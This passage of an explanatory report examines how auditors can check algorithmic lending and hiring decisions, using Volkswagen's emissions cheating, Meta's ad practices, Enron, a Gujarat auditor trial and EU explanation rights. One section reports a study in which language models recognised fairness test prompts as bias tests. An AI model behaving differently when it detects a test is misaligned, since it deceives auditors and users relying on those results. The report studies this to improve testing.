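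If she finds none, a better search might still find one. She must also test her chosen model on new applications, because the smallest gap among hundreds of models will be partly due to luck. The lender may also dispute what counts as equally accurate. In the study by Blattner and colleagues, for example, the model that removed the approval gap had a prediction error about 10% higher than the unregulated one.

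The choice of fairness measure also matters, because a company can meet a target without helping anybody. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the system Meta built under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department. The settlement compares each group's share of the times an ad is shown with its share of eligible users. If men and women should each get 50% but get 40% and 60%, the discrepancy is 10%. Meta could reduce it by showing the ad repeatedly to the same men, or by showing it to fewer women.

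The researchers ran the same advertisements with and without Meta's system. The system reduced the discrepancy, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. They then tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The outside reviewer that checks Meta's compliance would not have discovered this, because it recalculates the discrepancy from Meta's figures and runs no advertisements.

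### Tests that the model recognises

Even if the provider doesn't know about a test, a language model may recognise it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. Some requests asked for a ranking of four candidates who were identical except for their names, and the models ranked them equally every time. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

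This doesn't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which is sensible when the applications are otherwise the same. But the test couldn't have revealed a preference if there was one, so the researchers also mixed candidates of different quality, rotating the names to make each race appear equally often at each quality level and position. Without being asked, the models identified these requests as fairness tests only about 2% of the time.

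None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. To find out what disparities these comparisons could have missed, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from chance. In hiring, additional data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they couldn't rule one out in lending or triage.

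An auditor who finds no significant effect should report the smallest effect the test could have detected. In the 1,000-pair example with 90 split pairs, the smallest significant result is 55 to 35, a gap of 2 percentage points. The lender could easily pass with a real gap of 1 percentage point.

Details of the test can affect the results as much as the attribute under study. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the researchers couldn't establish that the difference was real. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to reverse the difference between Black and white names, but the groups had received different applications, and the effect vanished when the researchers compared matching applications.

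### What explanations can add

These tests rarely tell a refused applicant what she needs to know. In the 1,000-pair example, a Black applicant would learn that the lender favours white applicants on average, but not whether race decided her case. She might find out if she could resubmit her application with only her race changed, but if the answer stayed the same, she still wouldn't know whether to correct an error in her recorded debts or save for another year. Kline and colleagues could identify companies that discriminated, but not the policies responsible. Cen and Alur accept that queries may not provide the information someone needs to seek a legal remedy.

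Explanations can also suggest what to test. Rotterdam's model had 315 entries, which made far more combinations than anyone could try. The city's ranking of the entries put age first, and the journalists confirmed that changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. They chose which combinations to test partly from these single-entry results and partly from interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated for fraud. An auditor can't count on a lender's explanations to show her what to test, but she can ask applicants the lender refused what they suspect.

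## Emissions cheating and financial auditing as precedents

Carmakers and listed companies also supply much of the evidence that regulators use to judge them. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and kept pollution within the limits only during those tests. Volkswagen admitted this in its 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice.

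### How the software recognised a test

Regulators have traditionally tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a published speed profile, so anyone can repeat the test. The main American test takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km, with frequent stops.

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, worked out how Volkswagen used this predictability by studying engine software and technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software tracked the time t since the car had first exceeded a set speed, and the distance d it had travelled. For each official test it stored two curves, and the car was still consistent with that test as long as

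lower limit(t) ≤ d ≤ upper limit(t)

Once the car had gone outside every pair of curves, the software switched to road mode for the rest of the journey. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 17.8 km in under 11 minutes, so an ordinary motorway trip soon ruled out the American city test. Early versions of the software had no curves, but it had seven pairs by 2009 and later ten. The last three pairs were loose enough to match many tests, so the software also checked whether anyone had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second, which nobody needs to do when a car is on rollers.

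In test mode, the engine could recirculate more of its exhaust, which reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot and wears out the soot filter sooner. Volkswagen's larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution. They injected less of the solution on the road, which allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

The software started in test mode and switched to road mode only when it detected that the car was not being tested, because mistaking a test for ordinary driving could have exposed the company. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They changed the software to start in road mode and added the steering check to recognise tests more reliably. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it improved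 the cars.

Simpler methods can also defeat an emissions test. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned one of its catalysts less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, when most official tests are over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, because regulators tested cars with it off.

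### Measuring the same cars on the road

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides, where the legal limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

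| Car | Laboratory result, g/km | Result on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory comparison | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hills |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, though the study didn't name them. Both had passed the laboratory test easily. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so a cold start couldn't explain the excess emissions. The plea agreement puts the study's highest values at about 40 times the limit, and *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the same maximum.

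Thompson and colleagues had no access to the software. They measured exhaust emissions, as the laboratory did, so both tests were black-box tests. Theirs succeeded because the software didn't detect that the car was being tested. In the laboratory, a car with the cheating software and a clean car would both pass, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1. On the road, the two cars gave very different results.

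The road test didn't show why the results differed. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their summary didn't accuse anyone of cheating. California's regulator asked Volkswagen for an explanation. According to the plea agreement, supervisors then decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees blamed the discrepancy on driving patterns and technical issues, among other things. The regulator kept asking more specific questions, ran more tests of its own and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, about 17 months after some employees learned of the study, one of them disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that the cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road.

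Volkswagen's explanations were post-hoc and given in an adversarial setting. They delayed the regulator but did not mislead it permanently. The regulator had a measurement that Volkswagen could not explain away, and it could withhold something the company needed. A refused loan applicant usually has no such measurement and cannot withhold anything the lender needs.

Access to the software was useful once investigators knew what to look for. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of curves matching official tests. It averaged less than two minutes per file and found potential cheating software in 406 of the 924 files it could analyse. In 73 of these, every stored curve was switched off. However, the program was designed to detect Volkswagen's method and would have missed Fiat's timer.

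### How emissions testing changed

The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of emissions cheating in September 2015, and a week later it told manufacturers that it would also screen for cheating software. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. An EPA official told journalists that manufacturers did not need to know what the extra tests would be.

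A European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process before the scandal (ICCT 2014). The tests became binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise, but the EU later tightened this allowance. Since 2020 the Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine their manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

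A road test still has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could design a car to be clean only within them. But those limits cover a large part of ordinary driving, so such a car would be clean for much of its life.

Road tests also don't settle whether excess pollution is illegal. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to an account published by the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by a factor of more than six on average. Many manufacturers didn't deny reducing their emissions controls but claimed a legal exemption, such as the one for protecting the engine from damage.

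A regulator therefore still needs the manufacturer's reasons, and American law requires them in advance. As ICCT (2016) explains, a manufacturer applying for approval must list every device that alters the emissions controls, state what each one senses and justify its use. Volkswagen left its software off the list. The disclosure requirement didn't reveal the cheating, but it made Volkswagen liable for false statements. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. In this system, the manufacturer is liable for its explanation, and emissions are measured separately.

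### Meta's advertisement library

A regulator can make its searches predictable without publishing a test. Meta keeps a library of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that anyone can search by keyword. In December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents describing how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched the library for scams. Carrier Management (2025) carried the report, and Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) carried a corrected version.

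Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in Meta's ad library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Internal documents say the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months, the staff went four days without finding any fraudulent advertisements. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that such advertisements were decreasing, and Japan didn't introduce the requirement. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

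Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said this was not misleading. He said the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions did some good, unlike Volkswagen's cheating, which left the cars polluting as before. But the deletions also made the library a worse measure of the scams that remained. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulator's usual searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the searches find nothing, although 95% of the scams are still running. A regulator could get a better estimate by sampling advertisements at random or choosing new search terms each time.

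Godinot and colleagues cite this case as a reason to hide an auditor's queries, and describe Meta as monitoring the keywords that the regulators themselves used. Reuters reported something weaker, that Meta used the most popular searches among the library's Japanese users. That is worse news for auditors, because a company that can guess their queries doesn't have to observe them. (Language models can also recognise tests, as "Interpretability findings as evidence that an AI model is safe" describes.)

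The documents also suggest when a company will change its conduct instead. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost roughly $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. When Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company complied. In its tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in such markets by as much as 29%. But the system showed many of the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, so a regulator that measured only its own market would have overestimated the benefit.

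In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam advertisements violates the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads*). The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, and Meta can respond before any final decision.

### Company accounts and Enron

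A company's accounts resemble an explanation of an AI system in that the party with the most to gain from a good impression writes them. Investors rely on the accounts because an outside auditor, whom the company pays, checks them. The auditor asks the bank to confirm the company's balance, counts some of the stock in the warehouse, and traces a sample of sales to invoices and payments. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow published accounting standards.

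Enron, an American energy company, showed how this could fail. It moved debts and losses into separate entities it had set up. Under the accounting rules of the time, such an entity could stay out of Enron's accounts if outsiders provided at least 3% of its capital, among other conditions. Enron designed deals around this threshold. In late 2001, it admitted that some of the entities should have been in its accounts, lowered its previously reported profits by nearly $600 million, and went bankrupt within weeks.

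Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so the firm would have risked losing both fees by objecting. Andersen's staff also destroyed Enron documents as an investigation began. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had collapsed by then.

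Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made several changes to the relationship between companies and auditors:

- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can discipline them.
- Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.
- A committee of directors who are independent of management hires the auditor and sets her pay.
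- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and face prison if they knowingly certify false ones.
- Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

Companies still pay for their own audits. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones, and an opinion without enough evidence can still be correct. But the finding suggests that auditors need someone to check them, even under strict rules. It can't show how much the Act improved auditing, because Congress applied it to all listed companies at once and left no comparison group.

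### The trial in Gujarat

Better evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator.

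The trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest as they were. Under the new system:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever she reported.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
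4. In the second year, auditors whose figures agreed with the engineers' earned more.

The engineers also visited plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors more likely made them up than measured carelessly.

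Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was over the limit. The improvement also appeared in comparisons of reports from the same audit firm, so it didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

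The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, because random assignment made the two groups of plants comparable. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the results can't establish how much each one contributed. A reformer who copied only the central pool, for instance, might get a much smaller effect. (Independence rules for those who assess AI developers come up in "Who checks the evidence that AI developers supply".)

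### How far the analogies hold

All these cases depend on a quantity that a second person can measure. Two competent laboratories that test the same exhaust for nitrogen oxides should get nearly the same figure. The Gujarat engineers could catch a false report because they measured the same chimney as the auditor.

A feature attribution has no such check. In the income-and-area example, the attribution depended on the reference group, so a lender could dismiss an inspector's different result by saying she had used a different group. Even an independent inspector paid a fixed fee would have this problem, because she would have no true figure to report.

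The emissions analogy works much better for decisions. An auditor who applies to a lender as an ordinary customer does roughly what Thompson and colleagues did on the road, and can compare the results with those of the official audit. But Thompson and colleagues could take a car away and drive it for 4,000 km, while a lender keeps its model on its own computers and can change it overnight. A single refusal also seldom shows discrimination, whereas testing one car is enough to show that it pollutes too much.

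Accounting is closer to explanation, because many figures in a company's accounts depend on convention. Suppose a company buys a machine for £100,000. Spreading the cost over five years reduces annual profit by £20,000, while spreading it over ten reduces it by £10,000. Either may be defensible. Accounting standards limit this choice, make changes to it conspicuous and require the company to disclose it. A rule that fixed the explanation method and reference group would be a similar standard. Inspectors could check an attribution against it, much as investigators could establish that an Enron entity had less than 3% outside capital.

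Such a rule would have the same problems as accounting rules. A lender could design a model to suit the prescribed method, as Enron designed deals around the 3% threshold. Accounts also have a safeguard that explanations lack. Both ways of spreading the machine's cost eventually total the same £100,000, and a company that reports profits it never earned will eventually run short of cash. But if a lender attributes a refusal to income when it could equally have attributed it to area, no later event will expose the choice.

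## European rights to an explanation of automated decisions

In the European Union, a person refused a loan by a computer can ask how the decision was made, and the answer is supposed to describe what really happened. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. In the GDPR, the "controller" is the organisation that decides how to use personal data, and the "data subject" is the person the data describe. In a loan case, these are the provider and the decision subject.

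### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to express their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

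Articles 13, 14 and 15 require a controller that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the decisions for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Both require the controller to provide this information without being asked, while Article 15 applies when the person asks for it.

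The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble, not in any of these articles. The recital lists the right to obtain an explanation among the safeguards for automated decisions. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

Lawyers and computer scientists argued about this gap before the GDPR applied. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told machine learning researchers in 2016 that the law would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that legislators had left the right out of the binding text. They added that Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a controller obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain, so the phrase those articles share with Article 15 could refer only to a general description of the system.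 Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

A lender could satisfy the narrower reading with a leaflet saying that it considers income, debts and address. Under the broader reading, the lender would have to tell a refused applicant how her own income, debts and address led to the refusal.

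### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she couldn't afford it.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had broken Article 15. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court's ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough,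 although it had supplied nothing new. CK then sued the city.

The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data used for each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (ages 30 to 39, for instance)

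CK could have used these to recalculate her score. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check that the information was accurate. This resembles the comparison between applicants that Le Merrer and Trédan recommend.

The information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the agency's actual assessment had led the operator to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check whether it is true. It warned that otherwise any controller could send false information and the right would be useless.

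### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The controller can't refuse to give one on the ground that the process is complicated.

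A complex formula alone is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A detailed account of every step is not enough either. The person must be able to tell which of their data the controller used. The Court of Justice added that, for a credit score, the Vienna court could find it clear enough to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the form that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2017.

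CK had been refused despite her good rating. If the agency had prepared a separate profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it, and the agency would also have to explain why that profile's result differed from the one it had reported to her.

### A true explanation that the provider chooses

The words "actually applied" rule out some explanations. A lender that explains a refusal with a lawful rule invented to fit it, as in *The Bouncer Problem*, breaks the law even if the rule perfectly matches that applicant's case. It is also doubtful that an explanation from LIME would comply, because the lender never applied LIME's formula to anyone.

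But the judgment assumes that there are principles to report. A scorecard that adds up points has them, and the lender can state them. For a model with thousands of decision trees, the lender can truthfully state which data it used, which version of the model it ran and where the cut-off was. If it also attributes the refusal mainly to one input, it gives only one of several defensible answers.

A counterfactual avoids that problem, but the provider can still choose which true one to send, and there can be more than a hundred for one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a credit agency uses date of birth, address and sex, that a customer needs 60 points, and that a woman has 52:

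| Single change to her data | Her score after the change |
|---|---|
| An address in the next district | 61 |
| Ten years older | 60 |
| Recorded as a man | 62 |

Any of these changes would have got her the contract. An agency that wanted to avoid a discrimination claim would tell her about the address. She must be able to tell which data the agency used, so she would be entitled to know that it had used her sex. But she might never learn that her sex was enough to change the result.

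The judgment can support a stricter reading. Its phrase "a variation in the personal data taken into account" could mean all the data, which would require the agency to send the whole table. The Court also described this kind of information only as sufficiently transparent and intelligible, which concerns whether CK could follow it. A letter that is easy to follow can still leave out the most important fact. A national court could therefore require more than one convenient counterfactual, though the judgment doesn't oblige it to.

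The Court of Justice gave CK a right to a true explanation but no means of testing whether the one she received was true. The Vienna court had asked whether she could check what she was told. The Court answered a different question, holding that people can verify the accuracy of their own personal data under another part of Article 15. CK could use that right to correct a wrong date of birth, but not to find out whether the agency had really used the rule it described.

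The expert's list shows why this is hard to fix. CK could have verified her score with the formula and her own values, but the Court thought a formula too hard for most people to understand. A sentence about her address would be easy to understand, but she couldn't verify it, because she can't apply again from another address and compare the results. The judgment doesn't prevent a provider from sending both the formula and a plain explanation, but it requires only the plain explanation.

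CK noticed a problem because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. If the agency had told her that her credit standing was poor and that a different address would have helped, she would have had nothing to object to.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A controller that thinks an explanation would expose its secrets, or other people's data, must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

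This solves part of the verification problem, because someone independent can examine the method. An authority could, for example, read the expert's list of other people's scores without showing it to CK. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should then check the explanation's accuracy itself. The answer covers only the balancing of interests, although authorities also have a general power under Article 58 to obtain all the information they need for their work.

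The procedure begins only when the controller claims that something is protected. A lender that merely tells an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision has no need to make that claim, so it keeps its model private unless the applicant complains and the authority decides to investigate. A lender that openly refuses to explain is therefore the most likely to have to hand over its formula, while one that gives a misleading explanation may never have to.

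### Rulings since the judgment

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the credit agencies' trade association to the judgment. Austrian courts then began to apply it.

The Federal Administrative Court's ruling of 28 May 2025 (case W108 2230691-1) came from a separate complaint. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the complainant had asked a credit agency about his data and received a three-page reply in November 2018. The agency denied making automated decisions and claimed it had no specific scores for the complainant. During the court proceedings, it emerged that the agency had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018, indicating "very good creditworthiness". The court ordered the agency to explain within four weeks the procedure and principles it had actually applied. It rejected the claim of trade secrecy because the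 agency hadn't specified what was secret or, despite repeated requests, submitted the material for the court to assess.

The Court of Justice had already made the agency's defence that it made no decisions much weaker. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party's conduct depends heavily on it. Without that rule, the agency could have replied that the phone company made the decision, and the phone company could have replied that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

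In another Austrian case, the data protection authority found that a company had violated Article 22 by automatically calculating a score called the RiskIndicator and passing it on, according to the decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025). It also found that the company had failed to tell the man concerned that it made automated decisions or what logic they followed.

Austria's supreme administrative court has since limited who can request an explanation. A man had requested one from a credit agency in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. The lower court held that he was entitled to it because companies use such scores to decide whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The supreme administrative court overturned that ruling in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It held that the right applies only if a particular automated decision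 had legal effects for the person or affected them about as seriously. The possibility of such a decision is not enough, and the lower court hadn't established that there was one.

This is a reasonable reading of Article 15, which refers to decisions covered by Article 22. But a customer who is offered only payment in advance may not know that a score was the reason. The ruling also makes it harder for campaigners to compare many people's explanations, since each volunteer would first need to identify such a decision about themselves.

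An agency can sometimes end a case by supplying the information late. But in its ruling Ro 2023/04/0029 (2025), the same court refused to treat a case as closed after the agency gave a fuller answer, because the data protection authority still disputed that the answer was complete.

German courts disagreed in the weeks after the European judgment. On 4 April 2025, the regional court LG München II (2025) held that a company has met its duty once it declares that its answer is complete. The court added that suspecting the answer is inaccurate doesn't entitle a person to more information, and that the company may keep its scoring algorithm secret. That case went to appeal. On 29 April, another regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that a credit agency must explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy is no defence.

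Under the Munich ruling, a person who suspects that an explanation is false must accept it anyway, which turns the gap in the European judgment into a rule. The Bayreuth ruling gives the person much more information and suits a scorecard in which every factor has a fixed weight. If the agency used a more flexible model, it would still have to choose how to calculate the weights.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

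The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system the deployer and the system's developer the provider, so a bank that buys a credit model is a deployer. The right, set out in Article 86, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. People can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements if the decision seriously affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

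Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee consider the model's score before refusing. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't specify an explanation method or give the recipient a way to check the answer, so the deployer can similarly choose which true statements to give. A bank that bought its model may also know little about how it works.

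The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so formally that article already applies.

Article 86 almost certainly has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. Even if credit-scoring systems already counted as high-risk because Annex III lists them, the amended Article 111 would exempt those in use today. For high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly from that date on. (Prohibited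 practices and some large EU databases have separate rules.) Deployers of today's credit models therefore don't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

The same provision could delay the right well beyond 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* allows further copies of an older system to go on sale without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A lender that keeps its 2026 model can therefore remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. If it retrains the model every year on new data, it will probably argue that the design hasn't changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

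### What authorities can obtain

The AI Act gives regulators far more access than it gives the people affected. Under Article 74, the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems can obtain a developer's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Because these powers concern high-risk systems, they will matter little for credit and hiring before December 2027.

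An authority with the data and code could detect an edited model, but not one that the provider had picked from thousands. Detecting that selection would take a search plan registered in advance, as Chou and colleagues concluded, but the Act doesn't require one.

The 2026 amendment adds detailed powers for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. The AI Office can:

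- order companies to give it access to their AI systems and to explain them
- order them to keep data and documents
- enter business premises, copy records and question staff
- appoint outside experts and auditors

A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover can force it to give correct answers during an inspection. An order to keep documents could preserve models that a company would otherwise discard, if they still exist when the order arrives.

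The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a recruitment assistant based on the developer's own chatbot, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It doesn't supervise most banks' credit models, which stay with national authorities. (The rules for general-purpose models themselves come up in "Who checks the evidence that AI developers supply".)

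Equality bodies, which enforce laws against discrimination, can get documents too, but under the amended Article 77 they must ask the authority that supervises the system. That authority must give them what they need, obtaining it from the company if necessary. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

The amendment also addresses an obstacle to the tests described in "Testing decisions and outcomes instead of explanations". The GDPR restricts the use of data about race, religion and health, so a lender could object that it wasn't allowed to measure how its model treated ethnic groups. The new Article 4a permits companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do. However, they may not share the data with anyone else, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A lender can therefore test its own model,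 but it can't use this provision to give an outside auditor the data needed to repeat the test.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The proposal would have made clear that a company may rely on automated decisions for a contract even if a human could have made them. This would mainly have affected when companies may automate decisions, rather than what they must explain afterwards.

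EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states appeared to have dropped the change from their first compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this is due in February. As of December 2026, Article 22 is unchanged.

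### Whether the right is hollow

Critics can argue that these rights give people very little. The argument that Bordt and colleagues made in 2022 still applies after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the provider still chooses the explanation and the recipient still can't check it. The right is also slow to enforce. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in CK's case more than five years after a final ruling in her favour, and the complainant in the other Austrian case waited almost six and a half years for his. Few people will pursue a case for that long over a phone contract, and a company that expects them to give up has little reason to write its explanations carefully.

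Supporters can reply that an explanation is still useful because the company is liable for what it states. The agency that denied having scores for a customer was contradicted by its own records, and the agency that told CK she had good credit must explain why it told the phone company otherwise. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for violating people's rights under these articles. Fines that large can deter false statements if companies think they will be caught.

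The Austrian cases only partly support this reply. The statements that failed were about whether a score existed and what it was, and an authority can check both against an agency's files. But it could not tell from the files that a lender had named address as a reason when sex would have been an equally true one. To detect that, the authority would have to run the model with the applicant's sex changed.

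The right would therefore be more useful if the applicant could choose the counterfactual. The question "Would you have accepted me if I had been a man?" has a definite answer, and a data protection authority could use its powers under Article 58 to check the lender's answer. The Court of Justice left it to national courts to decide what kind of counterfactual information is enough, so a court could require a lender to answer such a question. But under the Munich court's approach, a woman who doubted the answer would have no right to anything further.

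## Credit denial reasons and hiring bias audits in the United States

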